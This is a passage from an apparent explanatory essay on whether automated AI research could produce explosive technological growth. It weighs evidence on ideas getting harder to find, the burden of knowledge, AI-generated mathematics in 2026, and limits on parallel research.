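| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Wheat, seed research, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton, seed research, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |
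| Companies, by sales, three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Ideas have become harder to find both in chip-making and in the economy as a whole, but this does not by itself rule out an explosion. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, each doubling of density would have raised density's growth rate by about 74%. If the number of researchers across the whole economy grew in proportion to productivity, each doubling of productivity would cut productivity's growth rate by about 80%. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay posted as a draft for comment, makes a similar point about ordinary growth.

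The chip industry's research effort grew far more slowly than chip density, so progress did not explode. Effort rose by about 0.2% for each 1% rise in density, which was just enough to keep density growing at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry could afford the extra research because demand for better chips was growing so quickly. A loop with a β of 0.2 would accelerate if effort rose by even slightly more than 0.2% for each 1% rise in density.

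A different value of λ would hardly change these results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a λ of 0.75 lowers the estimate of β, because some of the lost productivity then comes from crowding and not from the advance of technology. But λ falls in the same proportion. At a constant growth rate,

r = λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

and λ drops out. For chips, r is 35/6.8, or about 5, at any λ above zero.

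Crowding could take a form that the equation does not allow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an alternative in which ideas never get harder to find and the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Each doubling of the research workforce then adds the same number of percentage points to growth. If the workforce grew in proportion to the level of technology, growth would keep accelerating but would not become infinite at a finite date. This alternative fits the American record poorly because it implies that the 23-fold increase in researchers should have raised growth, which instead fell.

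*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) gives one reason crowding might matter. In its model, researchers in a larger community spend more of their time catching up with one another's work, so output per person falls even if the remaining ideas are no harder to find. The time needed to learn what earlier generations discovered could also lower output per person. Bloom and colleagues measure only the total decline, so their β may combine several frictions that would affect AI researchers differently.

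Three further cautions apply to the figure of 5 for chips. It counts equipment as well as labor, so it applies when laboratories and machines grow along with the number of researchers. If 1% more research labor, with no more equipment, raised progress by only 0.5%, r for labor alone would be 2.5. The chip industry also borrowed ideas from other fields, such as materials science. If that help grew over time, it hid part of the decline, and β for chip research on its own is above 0.2. Transistor counts are also only one measure of a chip, and r may be quite different if β and the number of researchers both refer to another measure, such as speed.

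Uncertainty about whose research to count matters less. Even the Intel-only figure, a decline of 13.6% a year, gives a β of 0.39 and an r of 2.6.

### Percentages or absolute amounts

Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, so as productivity grows, each idea must add more in absolute terms. A note in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this benchmark.

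Whether chip researchers have become more or less productive depends on how progress is measured. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold and research effort rose 18-fold. The number of transistors added to a chip each year per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold, while the annual percentage increase per researcher fell to an eighteenth of its initial level.

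Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* goes further and argues that percentages are the wrong way to describe productivity growth in general. In his model, new ideas add to productivity instead of multiplying it, so a falling percentage growth rate needs no special explanation. If he is right, the growth models that Bloom and colleagues criticize are wrong in a more basic way, because they were built to explain exponential growth that never happened.

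Even if growth is additive, research productivity in the American economy has fallen. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity in percentage terms fell 41-fold. Absolute gains per researcher therefore fell about 14-fold, so steady absolute gains still required far more researchers. The declines in the medical cases are also absolute, since they are measured in years of life and numbers of drugs rather than percentages.

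Whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms also matters for the explosion test. With λ at 1, absolute progress per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), so it rises as technology advances if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. r crosses its threshold at the same point. A workforce that grows in proportion to the technology therefore produces an explosion if each researcher's absolute gains are growing while percentage gains shrink, as in chips, but not if both are shrinking, as in the whole economy.

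### Patents without growth

Bloom and colleagues compare research spending with growth without observing the ideas that link them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents as a measure of ideas. It matches American patents from 1977 to 2021 to Census Bureau records on private employers, including the many companies that are not publicly traded. It then estimates separately how well research produces patents and how closely patents are associated with growth in sales per worker.

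Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly traded companies, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. Patents vary widely in importance, so Fort and colleagues used two measures of quality. One is the number of citations a patent receives from other companies within five years. The other counts "breakthroughs", patents whose text is unlike earlier patents but like later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar, even among publicly traded companies.

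They also compared each company with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its research spending typically got about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 39% more (the elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48). After accounting for research effort, they found a statistically significant general decline in patenting in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.

The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. Instead, the growth left over after accounting for a company's patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention regulation and market structure among the factors that can hold growth back even while people keep finding new ideas. An essay in Asterisk similarly argues that ideas have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

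How far this contradicts Bloom and colleagues depends on how much each patent adds to technology. If every patent raises technology by the same percentage, which is how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, then steady or rising patents per researcher mean that β is zero or negative and ideas are not getting harder to find. If every patent instead adds the same absolute amount, patents per researcher rise whenever β is below 1, including at 0.2, so research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense could fall while patents per dollar went up. Both readings are hard to reconcile with a β of 3.4, so if patents are a good measure of ideas, most of the economy-wide decline must come from something else.

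It is doubtful that patents are a good measure of ideas. Many companies keep inventions secret instead of patenting them, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may drive growth more than patented ones and may be getting harder to find. Patents could also be getting narrower or easier to obtain. That should weaken the link between patents and growth, but Fort and colleagues find that the link has held steady. This is a fairly good answer but not a complete one, because a company that patents more may be growing for some other reason. In the 2025 version of the paper, they also weighted patents by their estimated stock market value. On this measure, the response to extra research fell over time. Investors apparently expected less from each additional idea, which fits the view that ideas are as plentiful as before but lead to less growth.

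The two studies also cover different periods. Bloom and colleagues find a 41-fold fall for the whole economy, but a factor of about 24 came before the 1980s. Fort and colleagues' data begin in 1977, so their findings can explain away at most the remaining factor of 1.7. Ideas may well have become much harder to find in the middle of the twentieth century and not much harder since.

The unexplained drop in growth could itself involve ideas. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be learning less from one another's discoveries than they used to. A company's own patents would then help it as much as before, but the economy as a whole would benefit less from each one.

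### Higher returns that do not last

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that if corporate research were really losing 8% to 10% of its productivity every year, managers should have noticed and cut their budgets. Instead, research spending has grown. Bloom and colleagues can reply that harder research is still profitable if the results are worth more, as they think happened with chips. Growing budgets alone therefore don't show whether research productivity is falling.

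Ando and colleagues then measure the returns directly, using more than 670,000 yearly observations of American factories between 1976 and 2018. In the first part of this period, 1% more research spending was associated with 0.010% higher productivity a year later. By 2008–2018, it was associated with 0.019% higher productivity. The return on an additional dollar of accumulated research also rose, from 8.8% a year to 23.5% if research results lose 15% of their value a year, as economists commonly assume.

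When returns rise, companies should do more research until the last dollar spent only just covers its cost. The gap between 8.8% and 23.5% suggests that some cost of research has risen. Ando and colleagues found that research became slightly cheaper relative to other work, tax credits became more generous, and the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from 6.9% in 1982 to 1.2% in 2018. They found no sign that companies had more trouble adjusting their research budgets or had gained more power to hold down researchers' pay. The remaining possibility is that results become obsolete faster. An invention that will be worthless in five years has to earn much more per year to cover its cost than one that will last for twenty.

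One of their examples is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979. More than 18 rivals developed features to compete with it, and in 1983 Lotus released the program that soon displaced it. The research behind VisiCalc had worked, but it stopped earning money once a better program was on sale.

An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out a possible explanation. Ando and colleagues support this one with a separate estimate, based on how much companies cut their own research when rivals do more, which also points to sharply rising obsolescence. Both results cover only manufacturing, and manufacturers' share of American patents fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s, according to Fort and colleagues.

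A company's returns to research can also rise while research productivity falls across the economy. Part of what a company earns from a better product is money that its rivals lose, and a patent race can make research very profitable for the winner without adding much to total output. The equation that Ando and colleagues use also already includes diminishing returns. At the later elasticity, doubling a company's research raises its productivity by about 1.3%, and getting the same gain again requires another doubling. Their results show only that diminishing returns became less severe after the 1970s.

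### Fewer disruptive papers

Citations provide another kind of evidence. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that scientific papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" over several decades, as measured by the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores 1 if none of the later papers that cite it also cite the works it references, as though it had made them unnecessary, and −1 if they all do. Funk and Owen-Smith had already found a decline in the index across 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies.

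Critics have attacked both the index and the data. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest score, because the database cannot show later papers citing its references. If references are missing more often from the records of old papers, science will seem to have become less disruptive as record-keeping improved. Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite one of a work's references by chance. *Below the Surface* (2026) lists five groups of critics and notes that the size of the decline is especially disputed.

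*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding of a decline against the objection about missing references and collects studies that reach similar conclusions with other methods. Copara and colleagues (2024), for example, tracked concepts in biomedicine instead of citations between papers and found that newer ones were less disruptive. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2024) used economic data, such as how often new companies enter a market, and concluded that "creative destruction" in the United States has fallen substantially. This seems to conflict with Ando and colleagues' view that products replace one another faster than before. Both could be right if established companies now compete harder with each other while fewer new ones appear, but nobody has shown this.

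Some decline in disruptiveness seems likely because different methods find one, though the missing references and longer reference lists make its size very uncertain. The decline is weak evidence about β, because a paper that builds on earlier work can be as useful as one that replaces it. Chip research, for example, consisted largely of improvements to earlier work while chip density doubled every two years. A lower CD index also has several possible explanations, including that the important discoveries are running out, that reaching the frontier takes more learning, and that researchers in crowded fields overlook new ideas.

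### What AI researchers would face

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains why this dispute matters for AI. (One of Fort's coauthors works at the group.) If Bloom and colleagues are right, growth is slow because each researcher achieves less, and the remedy is more researchers, which AI could supply in huge numbers. But if Fort and colleagues are right, AI researchers might produce many more ideas without raising growth much.

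Even in the first case, the army's effect depends heavily on β. If research effort rose tenfold once, on top of its usual growth, and λ were 1, progress would at first be ten times as fast, then slow down as the easier ideas ran out. With the economy's β of 3.4, technology would end up about twice as advanced as it would have been otherwise, and growth would return to its old rate. With the chip industry's β of 0.2, technology would end up 100,000 times as advanced, if the pattern held that far.

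If ideas are getting harder to find, AI systems that do research will face the same problem, as Thorstad argues. They may search faster or notice things that people miss, but the easy discoveries will still have been made already. The economy-wide β is a poor guide to how quickly ideas would get harder to find in AI research. Bloom and colleagues' values for individual technologies range from −0.9 for cotton, when research on crop protection is included, to 7.2 for corn, so AI research needs its own estimate.

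Rivalry and slow diffusion might matter less for a single AI laboratory. An economy needs thousands of companies to adopt an idea before growth picks up, but a laboratory that finds a more efficient training method can use it in its next system without waiting for customers to buy anything or for other companies to change how they work. If a competitor releases a better product, the laboratory may lose revenue, but it can still use the method.

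Competition could still slow the loop in other ways. A laboratory that loses customers has less money for chips, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that established companies may be shifting toward "defensive" research that protects their market position. Laboratories also learn from each other, and if they kept more of their methods secret, some of each laboratory's additional AI researchers would spend their time rediscovering what the others already knew.

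## The time needed to learn what is already known

Research productivity can fall even if new ideas get no harder to find, because researchers may need more time to learn what they must know before looking for them. Economists call this growing requirement the burden of knowledge. It is easy to confuse with the fishing-out effect, since both can lower output per researcher as technology advances.

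Suppose that in 1950 a chemist trained for five years and then needed one year to solve a typical research problem. If training now takes ten years and a typical problem still takes one, the burden of knowledge has grown and there has been no fishing-out. If training still takes five years but a typical problem now takes two, there has been fishing-out and the burden has not grown.

### How inventors respond

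In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) worked out how inventors would respond as knowledge accumulates. His model treats knowledge as a circle, and each inventor chooses how wide a stretch of it to learn. The time this takes depends on the stretch's width multiplied by its depth, meaning how much there is to learn before reaching the frontier. If the depth doubles, an inventor can study for longer, learn a stretch half as wide, or do some of both.

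Inventors with narrower expertise also need more collaborators. An invention that draws on a tenth of the circle takes at least two people if each knows a twentieth, and at least four if each knows a fortieth. Jones argues that longer study and narrower expertise both reduce what one person can invent, and that this helps explain why growth did not accelerate in the twentieth century even though research expanded enormously.

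To test the model, Jones followed individual inventors through American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade. The probability that an inventor changed fields between patents fell by about 6% per decade. The model predicts the direction of all three trends.

Jones also compared fields, measuring the depth of each by the number of earlier patents in the chains of citations behind its inventions. Inventors in deeper fields specialized more and worked in larger teams, but they were about the same age at their first patent as inventors elsewhere. Jones calls this surprising. In his model, people avoid a field that takes much longer to learn unless it pays better, so those who enter a deep field learn a narrower part of it. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the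 theory harder to refute, because the theory now fits both an age at first patent that rises over time and one that is constant across fields.

In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors did their best-known work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Some of the increase could reflect an older population, so he separately estimated how productive people were at each age. Innovators at the end of the century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at the beginning, and they did not make up for it by producing more at older ages.

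Teams have kept growing since then. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) estimates that the number of authors per paper rose by 37% between 2010 and 2022. In engineering, the average team grew from 2.34 to 4.00 authors, while an index of how broad a paper's topics are fell by 11%. The range of knowledge that papers cited stayed about the same or widened slightly. Jones's model would predict roughly this pattern of larger teams needing the same range of knowledge to write narrower papers, although teams also grow for other reasons, such as expensive equipment.

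### Other explanations for the late start

Students do not have to learn everything earlier researchers knew. Calculus was new research in the seventeenth century, and teenagers now learn it at school. James Clerk Maxwell first wrote his theory of electromagnetism as about twenty equations, which later physicists reduced to the four in today's textbooks. Students can also skip whole subjects once a better technology replaces an old one. The burden of learning therefore grows only if useful knowledge accumulates faster than teachers can simplify it. The rising age at first patent suggests that it does, unless something else delays inventors.

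New fields can also reduce the burden, because their founders have little to catch up on. Jones and Bruce Weinberg (2011), in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, found that the share of prize-winning physicists who did their Nobel work by the age of 40 peaked at 78% in 1934, soon after the creation of quantum mechanics, and had fallen to 19% by 2000. So the burden can shrink as well as grow, and a science that kept opening new fields might avoid much of it.

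Training may also have lengthened for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Employers can demand higher degrees because more applicants have them, and funders can favor people with long records. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that close to 18% of the lead investigators funded by the US National Institutes of Health were 36 or younger in 1980, compared with about 3% in 2010. This decline is consistent with the funding explanation, though the paper lists increasing specialization as a very likely cause of the delay. These explanations apply less to Jones's patent data because nobody needs a grant to file a patent, although companies do hire inventors by their degrees.

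*against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions, as Fort and colleagues do, whether a shortage of ideas is what slows growth, and suggests wasteful research institutions as another possible cause. Waste would not explain why inventors change fields less often, so Jones's evidence for some burden of knowledge still seems fairly good. It is much less clear how much that burden has slowed growth.

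### What longer training costs

Books preserve knowledge after their authors die, but each generation has to spend years learning to understand it. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers who each train for 10 years and then work for 40, about 25 retire every year, and training their replacements takes 250 person-years of study. If training takes 15 years and researchers retire at the same age, careers last 35 years, about 29 researchers retire every year, and training their replacements takes about 430 person-years.

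The five additional years of training take up 12.5% of a 40-year career, so the field would have to train about 14% more people to get the same number of working years. But training lengthens by only 0.6 years per decade. At that rate, adding five years takes about 83 years, and the loss is about 0.16% a year. American research productivity fell much faster, by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, or about 2.7% a year. Bloom and colleagues' measure of productivity also leaves out most of the lost career time, because it counts spending on research and not years in school.

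Larger teams could matter much more. If each patent takes 17% more inventors every decade and nobody joins more projects than before, patents per inventor fall by about 1.6% a year, more than half of 2.7%. This estimate is probably too high, because Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose over the period. Inventors may have joined more projects or spent less time on each.

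Even the high estimate would not be enough for an explosion. If the burden of knowledge accounted for the same share of the economy's β of 3.4, and AI researchers escaped it entirely, their β would be about 1.4 and r would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, still below the threshold of 1. This calculation could understate the benefit, because team size does not capture every disadvantage of narrow expertise. For example, a specialist may never notice that another field has already solved part of the problem.

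### The mathematics of autumn 2026

An AI company can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned, and the same model can work in many fields. If the burden of knowledge is a large part of what holds people back, such a model should solve problems that stopped human specialists.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 open math problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so about 9% of them led to a published result. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress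 in mathematics*.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one sign error invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

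Some of the results seem to have depended on broad knowledge. One manuscript settles whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if the equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so it combines the theory of algorithms with specialized parts of number theory. Another manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. However, OpenAI used a different procedure for this result than for the typical three-hour results.

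Breadth of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz has spent much of her career on the conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes her reaction that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She already knew the related constructions, and the code was not one of them. Finding it seems to have taken skill at inventing mathematics as well as knowledge of earlier work.

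Speed must have helped too, since a model can try thousands of problems while a mathematician tries one. But only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, the kind of result most likely to come from fast searching alone. Most of the others are general proofs.

It is hard to say how much each of these advantages contributed. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the model wrote its proofs in one attempt or improved them repeatedly with Lean's help. Researchers could learn more by training an equally capable model on only one branch of mathematics and counting how many of the same problems it solved.

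The search for unusual elliptic curves separates speed from new ideas more clearly. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, but he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. In 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude beat that record within days, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*.

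By November, people using AI had found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 or 31. They had also found three of rank at least 32, after searching about 10^19 curves by one participant's estimate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new records used a technique Elkies introduced in 2006. The search found new surfaces on which the technique works well, but nobody, human or AI, seemed to have an idea that could settle whether ranks have an upper limit. Copying existing knowledge and searching quickly raised the record by three in a few months, after it had risen by one in 18 years. Progress then slowed because the problem needed something new.

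Mathematics is also an unusually favorable subject for this test. A proof needs no physical experiments, and a computer can often check it. A biologist who knew the whole literature would still have to wait for cells to grow, so removing the burden of knowledge might speed up biology much less.

The release gave people more to learn. Aaronson wrote the next day that almost nobody seemed to have understood any of the proofs, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games manuscript impossible to read without AI help. If people insist on understanding each result before building on it, human learning time will continue to limit progress. The model could build on a result before people understood it. Four other manuscripts in the release already cite the one on the zeta function.

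### What AI systems still have to learn

A model can only copy knowledge it has acquired, and researchers don't write down everything they know. A chemist may know by feel when a reaction is going wrong, and an engineer may remember a failed design that nobody published. This is probably less of a problem in AI research than in chemistry, because much of the work happens on computers that can record the code, settings and failures. But someone still has to write down the reasons for a decision.

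AI systems can also lose what they learn from their own work. A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed while people use it. During a task, the model can also use the text in its context window, which is limited in size. If it discovers something useful, the discovery won't be available in the next session unless someone saves it.

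Researchers in continual learning are trying to let models keep updating their weights after the original training. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights support many skills, so adjusting them to fit new material can damage old abilities. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own study material about short passages and then trained it on that material. Its accuracy on questions about the passages, answered without the text, rose from 33% to 47%. But when the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell.

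A simpler solution is for an AI agent to save what it found in a file for other copies to read, much as a scientist writes a paper. Every copy then has to read the notes, so a small burden of knowledge comes back, but reading takes minutes instead of years. Notes work best for facts and instructions. They may work less well for judgment that comes from practice, which is also hard to teach a student in writing.

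Training a new model is the closest AI equivalent of educating a new generation, and it may also take a large share of computing power. If a laboratory used a third of its computing power to train models and the rest to run them as researchers, it would devote slightly more of its capacity to learning than a person who trains for 15 years and works for 35, who spends 30% of that time learning. But each additional human worker needs schooling, while extra copies of a model need no further training.

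## Duplication and coordination among many researchers

Once a company has trained a model that can do research, running more copies takes only computing power. How much the copies add to progress depends on λ, the parameter for the stepping-on-toes effect in the Jones model. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, even if the remaining ideas are no harder to find. Economists usually represent all these losses with one number, but the losses have several causes, and AI researchers would avoid some more easily than others.

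### How researchers get in each other's way

Different researchers often do the same work. If ten laboratories work on one problem, and each has an independent 10% chance of solving it this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. With twenty laboratories it is 88%, so doubling the effort raises the chance of a solution by only about a third, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.43. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Some of this duplication is useful, since a second attempt may succeed where the first fails, and a repeated result is more trustworthy.

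Communication takes time too. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and 499,500 for 1,000. If each person needed ten minutes a week alone with each of the others, conversation would take an hour and a half of everyone's week in the small group and 166 of the week's 168 hours in the large one. Organizations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If the 1,000 people work in 100 groups of ten and only the group leaders talk across groups, 9,450 pairs remain, about 2% of the total, but most people then hear about other groups' work secondhand or not at all.

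Researchers also compete for attention. A field can publish twice as many papers, but each reader still has the same number of hours, so more of the results go unread.

Finally, some tasks have to be done in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, unlimited staff can make the project at most ten times as fast. (How long a single experiment takes is a separate friction.)

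### Brooks's law

The best-known statement of these problems comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Newcomers need training, and the people who train them stop programming to do it. Someone also has to divide the work again, and more people have to talk to each other.

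Whether the law holds depends on how much work is left. Ten programmers with 12 person-months of work remaining would finish in 1.2 months. Suppose their manager adds ten people who each need a month of training, which takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team then completes only 5 person-months of work in the first month. All twenty people finish the other 7 in about a third of a month, so the project takes about 1.35 months instead of 1.2. With 30 person-months remaining, the same hiring would shorten the project from 3 months to 2.25.

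Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification and based it mostly on his own experience. In Tarek Abdel-Hamid's simulations of software projects (1989), adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. So the law applies mainly to sudden additions. Copies of an AI model would avoid most of the training that new staff need, but they would still have to divide the work and communicate.

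### Large teams and large fields

In science, larger groups also seem to produce a different kind of work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured disruptiveness with the same kind of citation index as Park and colleagues. As team size rose from 1 to 50 members, disruptiveness fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Most of the difference in disruptiveness remained when the same person moved between small and large teams, so it is not only due to different people joining small and large teams.

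The index has the weaknesses that critics found in the work on declining disruption, such as sensitivity to the length of reference lists. People also choose their teams to suit the project, and some projects, such as building a particle detector, need large teams. Even if the finding is right, it is little evidence about λ, because improvements to existing ideas can add as much to technology as new ideas do. It does suggest that merging many small teams into one large team changes which ideas people pursue.

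*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field grew, its most-cited papers received a larger share of all citations and stayed among the most cited for longer. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields rarely became highly cited, and those that did rarely got there by spreading gradually from reader to reader.

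Chu and Evans attribute this to overload. Reviewers and readers with too many papers to read interpret each one by relating it to a few well-known works, so an unfamiliar idea gets little attention. This is plausible, but citations measure progress only indirectly. Researchers may keep citing a famous method out of habit while using newer ones. A field also usually gets older as it grows, so its basic results may already be settled.

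### A ceiling on parallel work

The Jones model represents all of these losses as a lower λ. But taken literally, it still implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, a factory whose engineers would need five years to double its productivity could do it in ten minutes with about 17 million times as many engineers.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses a robot factory to illustrate the limits of adding researchers. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, the factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes. Engineers have to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, and they will probably need several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Without one, adding engineers cannot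 eliminate the time these steps take.

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, calls such tools "parallelization technology". The term covers anything that helps people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results, including software that manages teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort is limited to the effort available or the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. Better technology can raise the second limit.

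He distinguishes three cases for fully automated research:

1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as the research workforce. Extra researchers always find useful work, and the standard result holds.
2. The ceiling rises faster than technology but more slowly than the workforce. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

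The Jones model gives a numerical version of these cases. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to technology, A, and the ceiling rises by π percent for each 1% rise in A. Once the ceiling limits research, growth accelerates only if λπ is greater than β, the fishing-out effect. The table uses the invented values from earlier, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| Rise in the ceiling for each 1% rise in A (π) | Change in the growth rate with each doubling of A | Result |
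|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | +23% | Explosion at the usual speed |
| 0.8% | +10% | Slower explosion |
| 0.625% | None | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.4% | −12% | Growth fades |

(In this version the workforce grows exactly as fast as A, so the line between the second and third cases falls at β/λ, or 0.625.)

This weakens the usual inference from historical data. The returns to research effort, r, are about 5 for computer chips, which suggests that chip research would explode if the number of researchers grew with chip density. But Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. If so, the historical record is weak evidence of what happens at the ceiling. An r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

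Trammell argues that even a laboratory with a vast number of chips could not run every possible experiment at once. If each parameter, or weight, in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would still be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and good choices depend on earlier results.

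He leaves open whether the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion, because hardly anyone has tried to measure it. He proposes measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers would look for the point at which additional agents mostly repeat work or slow each other down, then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moves. Measuring that change matters most for an explosion, since it shows how quickly the ceiling can rise. In his technical paper, he also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently of each other, different teams could have found them at the same time, but if each depends on the one before, extra teams would have helped much less.

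### More researchers and better researchers

The Jones model also treats researchers as interchangeable units, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and in his own model he assumes, without having measured it, that AI systems can't do some tasks until they become more capable, however many copies run. Within each task, he still counts an excellent result the same as several adequate ones.

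Whether many beginners can match one expert depends on how large the gap in ability is. Suppose the quality of beginners' attempts follows a normal distribution. If an expert's typical attempt is five standard deviations better than the average beginner's, about one beginner's attempt in 3.5 million will be at least as good. At ten standard deviations, it is about one in 10^23. Somebody also has to recognize the good attempt among millions of bad ones.

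Large numbers of weaker AI systems sometimes beat a stronger one when a computer can score the attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol. On one task, formalizing a theorem (rewriting its proof in a proof-checking language such as Lean), a single GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a team of ten Qwen agents. But eight Qwen teams, which together cost as much as five GPT-5.6-sol agents, achieved a best score of 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the five agents. At equal cost, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks.

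So Tadepalli's claim is too strong for tasks with a reliable score. It is more convincing for choosing which research question to work on, since nobody can quickly score a million proposals.

### Dividing up the largest proofs

In 2026, teams of AI agents completed two proof projects that would have taken people years. Anthropic reports that dozens of copies of its Claude system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A human researcher gave only occasional high-level instructions.

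The first attempts had failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, although they all ran on the same model. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, which enabled the agents to succeed. They used the map to choose what to prove next and searched plain-language descriptions for theorems they could reuse. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, describes it as dividing a project into "missions" that people and agents can tackle in parallel. This is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense.

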